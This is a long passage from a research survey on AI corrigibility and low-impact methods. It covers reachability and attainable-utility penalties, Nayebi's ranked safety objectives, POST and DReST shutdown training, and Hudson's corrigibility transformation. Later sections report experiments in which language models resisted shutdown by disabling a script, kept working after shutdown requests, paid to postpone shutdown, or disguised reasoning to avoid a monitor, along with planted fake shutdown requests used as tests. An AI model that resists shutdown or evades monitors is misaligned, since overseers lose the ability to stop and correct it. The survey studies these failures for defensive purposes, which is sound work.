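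Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each fail once in 100 dangerous situations, all three fail together once in a million. But the break-in penalty, the maintenance penalty and the power limit all use the agent's learned model and run on the same core. If one error in the model defeats all three, they may fail together as often as once in 100 such situations. A locked door, or a guard who responds to the alarm and can cut the power, doesn't depend on what the agent predicts.

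## Penalties computed from the agent's own estimates

A list of forbidden events protects only what someone thought to include, so it may omit the pipe under the sink. A designer could instead penalize the robot whenever it makes some states unreachable. A broken vase can't be restored, so breaking it makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. A robot that tracks which states it can still reach could count this loss without a sensor for broken vases.

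Krakovna and colleagues, whose conveyor-belt vase came up earlier, build such a penalty from two states. At each step the agent receives

*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *b*),

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *s* is the state the agent has reached and *b* is a baseline state, which represents how things would otherwise be. The function *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β is now just the weight of the penalty. The weight allows for damage that a task requires. A large reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the few points gained by walking through a vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

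### What the robot can still reach

Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is the highest expected value of γᵣ^*N* that any policy can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps to *y*. If γᵣ is 1, this is simply the best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_*y* max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

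where |*S*| is the number of states.

Suppose the robot can be in the hall, the attic or the store room, and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes six states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all six, because it could break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only three. With γᵣ at 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is 3/6, or 0.5, and there is no penalty for driving to the attic because the robot can drive back. If β is 10, the robot loses 5 points for breaking the vase, more than the 1 point it gains from the shortcut.

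The robot's description of the world has to distinguish a whole vase from a broken one, even though the formula doesn't mention vases. If the designers leave the vase out of the state because the delivery task doesn't need it, the house has three states and the robot gets no penalty for breaking the vase.

Each additional breakage also adds less to the penalty. A second vase doubles the number of states, so breaking the first adds 0.5 and breaking the second adds only 0.25. In a cabinet of ten, breaking the last vase adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help, although people would have to teach the agent which states matter.

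### What the robot can still achieve

In attainable utility preservation, Alex Turner and his colleagues extended this idea from reaching states to doing tasks. The designer picks several auxiliary reward functions, which can be quite arbitrary, and the agent loses points if its action changes how well it could do on them.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the method as follows. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the highest discounted total that the agent could earn on auxiliary task *i* after taking action *a*, and let *a*₀ be a baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent then maximises

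*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀).

Suppose the auxiliary tasks are putting flowers in the vase, fetching things from the attic and parking at the charger, and the robot could earn 8, 5 and 7 points on them if it stood still now. Breaking the vase reduces the 8 to zero, so the penalty is λ × 8/20. Taking the attic key from the owner's desk might raise the 5 to 9, and the penalty would then be λ × 4/20. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses because it uses the absolute difference, whereas relative reachability counts only losses.

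Holtman's maintenance penalty for the car factory is similar, with the electric payload as its only auxiliary task.

### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues tested these penalties in 2018 with a simple Q-learning agent in small gridworlds. Each run had 10,000 episodes. The agent acted at random at first and did not explore in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged 20 runs and rescaled the scores so that 1 meant the best desired behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour each world was designed to expose.

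The most obvious baseline is the starting state. One test environment is a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person who eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0, because the agent removed the dish every time. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it would have counted as a loss of reachable states, and the agent prevented it.

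The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Every penalty with this baseline came close to a perfect score.

The conveyor-belt vase task reveals a different problem. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt before it breaks, and the 20-step episode leaves plenty of time afterwards. An agent with no penalty lifted the vase off and usually left it alone, scoring 0.98. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent scored 0 because it collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

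In the inaction world the vase is broken, so a whole vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. The loss of reachability is small. If the agent would need four steps to get the vase broken and γᵣ is 0.99, the reachability of a state with a broken vase is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, instead of 1. But the agent has no more reward to collect, so even a small repeated penalty is worth avoiding. With γᵣ at 1 and a penalty only for losses, the agent left the vase off the belt, because it could still break the vase later and so had lost no reachability. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call undoing the rescue in this way offsetting.

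The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase, at the same step as it earns the 50 points. From then on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline. Every penalty with this baseline did well on both belts.

The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage, so the agent is never penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing from now on, one starting from the current state and one from the baseline state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline, partly because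 doing nothing then always gets a penalty of zero.

Doing nothing can be a very poor standard for comparison, however. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, a robot next to a leaking pipe gets no penalty for wetting the floor, because the leak would have wet it anyway.

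Two more worlds tested the measures of deviation. In the box world, an older measure called unreachability, 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*), scored 0 with every baseline. It measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, which the agent can't do exactly after pushing the box in either direction. A box stuck in a corner therefore brings no larger penalty than a box the agent can still move. The last world has an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. Disabling the switch lets the agent reach more states, so a penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage disabling it.

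| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility take the dish | No failures | No failures |
| Vase on belt | No failures | Most versions put the vase back | No failures |
| Box | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |
| Off switch | No failures | Versions that count only losses disable it | Not tested |

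The researchers had advantages that a household won't have. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best average on a performance score hidden from the agent. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which the researchers describe as intractable beyond gridworlds.

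### The penalty at switch-on

A designer can program the formula into the robot before it starts acting, but the robot has to estimate *R* from experience. In the 2018 experiments, the agent's initial estimate treated every state as unreachable from every other.

In the six-state house, the robot would at first penalize itself 1/6 for breaking the vase, because it counts only the baseline state as lost. It would penalize itself the same amount for rolling into the attic. The detour takes two more steps than the shortcut, so the untrained penalty makes the shortcut look better than it did without a penalty, though standing still looks best.

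The estimate can improve without any breakages. As the robot drives around while the vase is whole, it learns that it can get from each room to the others. It has never seen a broken vase become whole, so it still treats the three states with a whole vase as unreachable once the vase is broken. The calculated penalty for a breakage is now 0.5, which is correct. But the robot also has to predict that a nudge will break the vase, and it is no better at this than a robot with the ordinary vase penalty.

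"The planner subtracts β times its estimated loss of reachability" is therefore an internal property that holds from the first step. The robot may take a long time to satisfy "The robot leaves the house as it could have been", which is a property of the world.

Even with good estimates, these penalties miss some harms. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that they protect the agent's own options. If the robot locks the owner in the bathroom and keeps the key, it can unlock the door at any time, so with γᵣ at 1 it has lost no options. The paper instead proposes limiting harm to the person first, then letting the agent pursue its own objective within that limit.

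### Language-model agents

Overman and Bayati list three obstacles to using attainable utility preservation in practice. Someone has to compute the best achievable total for every auxiliary task, nobody has a principled way to choose λ, and the method gives no guarantee about how often the agent does harm. They replace the totals with scores from other language models and adjust λ as the agent acts.

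The experiments used text adventure games, where an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose among about five actions at each step. Five smaller models scored every action for concerns such as harm and honesty. The penalty was the total difference between their scores for an action and for a baseline action. λ rose after an avoidable ethical violation and fell slightly after a step without one. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

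| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target nearly halved the violations without reducing the reward. But λ started at zero, so the agent ignored its overseers at the first step and became cautious only after doing something wrong. The theorem therefore allows the average to exceed the target early on. With Overman and Bayati's step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.05, it would allow an average of 0.14 over 100 steps if a λ of 0.8 were enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. They warn that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

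These games have no action for doing nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations from a list of 13 kinds, including stealing and betrayal. The agent's penalty therefore depends on a list of bad events through its baseline, even though the penalty itself is defined without reference to any.

Other recent penalties for language-model agents apply directly to a specified harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favours for one another that can damage the work of a team that isn't present. A penalty for this damage reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 per cent of favours, down from 77.5.

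Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalised destructive commands while training a small model on command-line tasks. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success showed no clear difference, at only about 10 per cent with or without the penalty. When they trained with a penalty and no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run. The easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing, as with the robot parked by the front door.

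Unrequested changes are common enough to matter. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models changed something without permission in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. For example, a model might answer a customer's email and also comment on an internal ticket that nobody had mentioned. A rule requiring confirmation reduced these changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

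Reachability would be a natural way to decide which actions need confirmation, but Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) report in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that researchers on language-model agents have mostly studied side effects when evaluating a finished agent. Their method labels each tool by its effect. A "destructive" tool does something nobody can undo, such as sending an email, which the recipient will have read. A person supplies the label, so the agent doesn't have to work out what it could still reach.

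Small models trained this way learned to ask before using destructive tools, but did so much less often with tools they hadn't seen in training. They had learned to associate asking with the tools' names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

To estimate lost options itself, an agent would need a model of the consequences of its actions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents mostly lack one. Tests of such models can be misleading. An earlier version of the paper reported 36 times fewer safety violations with a causal model than with an ordinary neural network, but the causal model had learned no causal connections in any run. The test had checked only whether the model predicted that setting a variable to a value gives it that value.

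### Five objectives in strict order

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes low impact one of five objectives and ranks it below three others. The design starts from a one-round game. An assistant can take a planned action immediately, which disables its off switch, or propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the assistant off. It can also send messages and shut itself down. Neither the assistant nor the person sees the whole world state.

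| Rank | Objective | Score | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or shutting itself down | The assistant's own move |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | Minus the change in the chance that the switch works | The switch |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence it sends is true, −1 otherwise | The facts it describes |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in several auxiliary scores | Whatever those scores measure |
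| 5 | The task | Between −*B* and *B* | The result of the task |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives. Suppose *B* is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1. Weights of 210, 102, 101, 100 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting is worth 420 points more than acting unasked, and the assistant could gain at most 406 points on the other four objectives together. The smallest impact penalty subtracts 10 points, and the task can offset at most 2 of them.

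Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, every optimal assistant waits for approval, doesn't change the chance that the switch works, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. It pursues the task only after meeting these requirements. The assistant could still do harm, because a person might approve a harmful proposal. Nayebi's proof that the assistant is beneficial on average assumes that the person switches it off whenever the evidence suggests that acting is worse than stopping, and that stopping is not itself harmful on average.

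The assistant can defer from the first step. The deference score depends only on the assistant's move, so a designer can program it exactly. With the weights above, the assistant would still wait even if its other estimates were random, provided each stayed within its permitted range. The switch, truthfulness and low-impact objectives depend on facts about the world that a new assistant may get wrong.

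A second theorem covers such errors by limiting the probability of a failure to a constant times the error in the total score and in the assistant's planning. For the weights above, a limit of 5 per cent requires the total score to be accurate to about 0.09 points, even if the planning is perfect. If all the error came from the impact objective, that estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. An untrained estimate would be far less accurate, so the theorem would give no guarantee.

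The extension to many rounds also covers sub-agents, which Holtman's proofs left open, by requiring every sub-agent to inherit the same five objectives. But its other conditions are very restrictive. They can hold only if the discount factor is below 0.1, so that a reward one round away counts for less than a tenth of a reward now. With the example weights, the discount factor must be below 0.008. The upper bound on the probability of failure then grows more than tenfold with each extra round, and after ten rounds it is over a billion times as large as for one round. The guarantee of a net benefit requires the average task score to be at least *B*, the highest possible score, even in the worst case.

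Nayebi also considers an attacker who rewrites the assistant's objectives. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

This penalty also depends on the choice of baseline. The 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* compares the assistant's beliefs after its move with its beliefs before it. If the cat broke the vase in the meantime, the change would count against the assistant, as the eaten sushi did. The version published in February 2026 uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the assistant isn't penalized for what the cat would have done anyway.

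The 2025 version also suggests how to measure each objective in a language model: deference by the probability that the model produces a stop signal, and low impact by a distance between the model's internal representations. The 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and leaves learning the objectives to later work. A distance between representations is easy to compute, but it may not reflect how serious an effect is. Breaking a vase, for example, might change the representations less than repainting a wall.

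## Language models trained not to resist shutdown

Holtman's agent is indifferent to shutdown because a programmer wrote its planner that way. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes its decision procedure. Training gradually changes those numbers so that the model's answers earn more reward. Designers who want the model to accept shutdown can choose the reward and the training examples, but they then have to find out what the network has learned.

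### From the reward to the network

In a typical theorem about a training reward, every policy that maximises the reward has some property. The theorem applies to a trained network only if the network maximises the reward, including in situations that never came up in training. Training often fails to find a policy that maximises the reward. It also can't distinguish between two networks that act the same on every training example but differently elsewhere.

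Suppose a designer rewards the household robot for stopping when the owner presses a red button, and all 1,000 practice runs take place in daylight. One network might learn to stop whenever the owner presses the button, and another to stop only if the room is also bright. Both earn full reward, so no theorem about the reward can show which one the designer has. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) warns that imperfect training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but doesn't do so outside the situations its designers evaluated.

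*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a mathematical version of this worry. Suppose the robot has learned to value being shut down at 10 points, received once, and each visit to a charging bay at 1 point. Its discounted visits to the bay add up to 5 points, so it prefers shutdown. If the two values are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 point and the visits add up to 50, so the robot avoids shutdown. If training never included either state, both sets of values fit the training equally well.

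If every set of values that fits the training is equally likely, the robot will accept shutdown at most half the time, and less often if there are more places like the bay. Thorstad (2026) rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that networks learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He seems right about the probabilities, but the swap still proves that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new situation. Someone therefore has to test how far a particular lesson carries over.

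### No preference about run length

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains why useful agents might interfere with their own shutdown. Under some fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Agents that distinguish outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference. More patient agents will give up more now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

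In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposed training agents to have no such preference. A trajectory is a complete run of the agent up to its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps. The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- the agent has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length;
- it has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

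"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one run to another if it picks that run every time, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. POST refers to when the agent stops, but has no term for a blocked button or a restrained human. A tester can estimate whether an agent satisfies POST by offering it the same choice many times, without the access to internals needed to check a property of a planner's code.

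Thornley argues that such an agent wouldn't have to choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent in the real world never gives any run length a probability of exactly zero. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore leave the same run lengths possible and differ only in how likely each one is. POST itself doesn't require a random choice between gambles of this kind.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it gets one fewer paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to reach a second step.

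| Choice | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists. Thornley argues that an agent satisfying POST will allow shutdown, in four steps.

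1. With three further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, POST extends from runs to gambles. The agent then has preferences only between gambles that leave the same run lengths possible.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to make one outcome likelier than another if it has no preference between them. Someone who would happily accept any flavour of ice cream won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one.
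3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability between run lengths, a property called Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible run length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it. In the table, allowing shutdown is better in both columns, by 1 to 0 and by 3 to 2.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. For nearly every way of resisting, there is then a way of allowing shutdown that Neutrality favours.

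Neutrality leaves some choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user 1 dollar now and nothing later, or nothing now and 3 dollars if it is still running at the next step. The first option is better if the agent is shut down before the next step, and the second is better if it keeps running. Thornley adds conditions that produce a stronger rule, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utility for each run length, ignoring how probable each length is. If a dollar counts equally in both runs, the first option scores 1 + 1 and the second scores 0 + 3, so the agent chooses the second. This resembles Carey and Everitt's causal indifference, where the agent gives shutdown and survival weights that its actions can't change.

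### Where the argument fails

Thornley describes an agent that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. The agent gains nothing by choosing another site, so step 4 doesn't apply. The household robot could block the kitchen panel in the same way. Thornley recommends having several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by chance.

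In a harder case, surviving an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose that the agent in the table would expect 10 paperclips, instead of 2, if it resisted and kept running. Resisting is now worse for a short run and better for a long one, so Neutrality doesn't rank either option above the other. Neutrality+ wrongly favors resisting if utility is the number of paperclips, because resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3.

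Thornley expects such cases to matter little. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent should put almost no effort into resisting and would almost always fail. In his numerical example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of surviving from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent. This prediction about what agents will believe is less certain than the proof.

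The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. POST alone does not rule this out, according to a comment on the online post of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thornley notes that exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that it would be hard to change a copy's preferences without damaging its abilities. Holtman also relied partly on a similar expectation to address the sub-agent problem.

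### A reward for varying the length

Training a network to choose at random is awkward, because an ordinary reward favours whichever choice earns more. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for the purpose, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent faces the same situation many times in a series, without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, it earns

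λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

for collecting a coin of value *c*. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this run length in the series, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length.

The fraction *c*/*m* removes the advantage of a longer run. Suppose the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach one worth 4. Each coin is the most valuable one available in a run of that length, so collecting either gives a fraction of 1.

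The first factor rewards variety. With λ at 0.9 and two possible run lengths, an agent that chose the long run in round 1 gets about 0.95 for choosing it again in round 2 and 1.05 for switching. After ten long runs in a row, another long run would earn 0.59 and a short run 1.69. An agent that remembered its choices could earn the higher amount by alternating, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length with equal probability.

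NEUTRALITY is the entropy of an agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. USEFULNESS is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises the expected total reward over a series of more than one round is fully neutral and fully useful. Their simple agents learned to be neutral and useful in a gridworld.

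In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with a reward for coins alone. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Agent | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
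| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

By the theorem, an optimal policy scores 1 on both measures, so these networks are not optimal in the new gridworlds. A split of about 79 to 21 between two lengths gives a neutrality of 0.75. Even so, training had a large effect, and the DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins than the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the enforced randomness kept the DReST agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

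### Two language models after training

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task, such as writing a policy memo, and offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs a probability of 99.5 per cent and Llama 78.9 per cent. After training, on 500 prompts about new kinds of tasks, Qwen gave them 48.7 per cent and Llama 50.2 per cent, and both models almost always picked the better result for the length they chose. Their behaviour on this test was very close to what the theorem describes.

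But POST is only a step towards Neutrality, so the researchers wrote another 500 prompts in which a model could accept a worse result to influence its shutdown. In one, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a speech that scores 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late, with a speech that scores 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the effort lowers the scores to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent would never do it.

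| Model | Mean probability of paying | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen after training | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama after training | 22.7% | 0.0% |

The models were trained only on choices between certain outcomes, so this is evidence that the effect of training generalizes to gambles. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero in every row. If the trained Qwen's answers were sampled, it would still pay to postpone shutdown on about three prompts in ten. An earlier experiment used a smaller Llama model and made it explicit that the model could influence a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

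The control prompts suggest that the two models learned somewhat different behaviours. When influencing shutdown made the result better for every run length, Qwen favoured it, as Neutrality requires. Llama still tended to avoid it, and did the same when influencing shutdown made the result no worse. The training prompts offered no way to change the odds of shutdown, so they could not have corrected a general tendency to avoid changing them.

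All these prompts stated the probabilities and scores and asked for a single letter. An agent doing real work would have to notice that an action affects its shutdown. Supporters of POST hope it will carry over to such cases more reliably than good values would, because it is a simple condition and trainers can observe a run's length directly. The researchers say this hypothesis still needs testing. The proposal depends on it, because POST can't serve as a failsafe for when good values go wrong if it is just as hard to instil as they are.

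### Making refusal free

Another approach changes what the agent gains from refusing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts with an agent whose goal is to reach a target tile. To get there, it must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Forbidding the agent to refuse a request gives it a reason to press the button first, while rewarding it for accepting gives it a reason to linger and trigger requests.

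Hudson's construction works on nearly any goal:

1. The agent gets the ability to refuse an update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing one.
2. A new goal replaces the original one. For each action, the agent immediately receives the total it could have expected under the original goal *if it had refused all updates*, whether or not it refuses. It cares about nothing beyond this immediate reward.
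3. The agent receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The new reward for an action *a* is *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) + δ if the agent accepts updates and *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) if it refuses. *Q* is the expected total under the original goal, and *a*₀ is the same action combined with refusal.

Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the discount factor is 0.9, and δ is 0.1. The direct route takes four steps and has a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown request. The route past the button takes six steps.

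| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Direct, accept | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Button first, refuse | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Button first, accept | 5.3 | 5.4 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to stop. If the designers only removed the refusals, it would press the button. The transformed goal makes it go straight to the target and accept being stopped.

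Hudson proves that the transformation makes a goal corrigible if the original goal places no value on its own survival. Hudson also proves that the transformation does not reduce performance before an update request arrives, provided an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. An agent could still prevent updates if doing so carried no penalty, so Hudson advises designers to attach at least a small penalty to any interference. Holtman's agent needed the same precaution with its stop button.

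Whether the agent accepts shutdown depends less on learning than whether it takes the route past the button. In a planner that calculates the formula exactly, accepting scores δ higher than refusing for every action, even if the planner's estimates of *Q* are random, but its choice of route depends on those estimates. An agent that always accepts will also gather little direct evidence about what would have happened if it had refused, which probably makes *Q* hard to learn well. Training a network on this reward also doesn't guarantee that it will calculate the formula.

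In Hudson's gridworld experiments, standard training produced agents that avoided updates, and the transformation prevented this. The language-model experiment involved no training. Hudson instead described the transformed goal in the prompt, which greatly reduced how often models disguised their written reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This is useful evidence about how models follow an instruction, but it doesn't establish what a model trained on the transformed reward would do.

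Hudson also criticises Thornley's approach for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. In the investment example, if the chance of another step were 1 per cent, earning a dollar now would be worth 1 dollar on average, while investing would be worth only 3 cents. A Neutrality+ agent that gives the two run lengths equal weight would still invest. Thornley lets designers choose those weights in training, but the agent can't adjust them when it learns that it is about to stop.

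### Models that kept working

Companies have not generally built their models to satisfy either condition, so experiments on ordinary models measure behaviour that other training happens to produce. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave 13 models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a script. Partway through, a message warned the models that running the script again would shut them down. The researchers counted it as resistance when a model still managed to answer later problems.

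According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

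Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt explained that they could comply by continuing to call the script. The models also stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased their resistance if they had a drive for self-preservation. The results fit better with models trying to finish a task under conflicting instructions. Even so, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths is still a problem for anyone trying to stop it.

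Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested a wider range of situations. They took records of agents at work, cut each off at some point, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). With seven models, six wordings and ten cutting points, this made 63,000 tests.

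Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. A model should ignore these fake requests. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
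|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to verify requests, those that stopped most readily for real requests were mostly also the easiest to stop with fake ones. Holtman avoided the need to judge whether a request was real by having his agent accept any signal from the terminal and leaving security to the terminal itself. The signature check serves a similar purpose, but a language model has to decide to use it and then to act on the result. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

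On both benchmarks, models usually failed by continuing to work on the task, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed most failures. Few failures looked like attempts at self-preservation. Some models questioned the request, and others tried to finish the task before stopping. Kimi was told that its token budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

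### Obedience is not indifference

These experiments measure whether a model stops when told to. Holtman's S2 concerns what an agent does earlier, before it is settled whether the stop signal will be sent. An agent could obey every order it received and still work to keep orders from arriving. An agent that is indifferent to whether orders arrive could also ignore one, if nobody had connected the signal to its behaviour.

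A test of indifference would need matched runs like the earlier ones for S2, in which two copies of a model get the same task and only the source of the shutdown decision differs. In ShutdownMod, every test contains a shutdown request by definition. In the original record, the work continues without one, but a different model may have produced that record. The maths experiment, as Thorstad describes it, compares different instructions about shutdown. A matched version could warn half the models that the script will shut them down and the other half that it will change the colour of the screen.

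ShutdownMod could probably supply such pairs easily, because it already restarts different models from the same point in a record. The speech for the mayor comes closer to the question, since the model chooses before the shutdown and can influence it. But it tests whether the model gives something up to change the odds of shutdown, and doesn't hold the task fixed while varying who controls those odds.

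### Is neutrality worth its cost?

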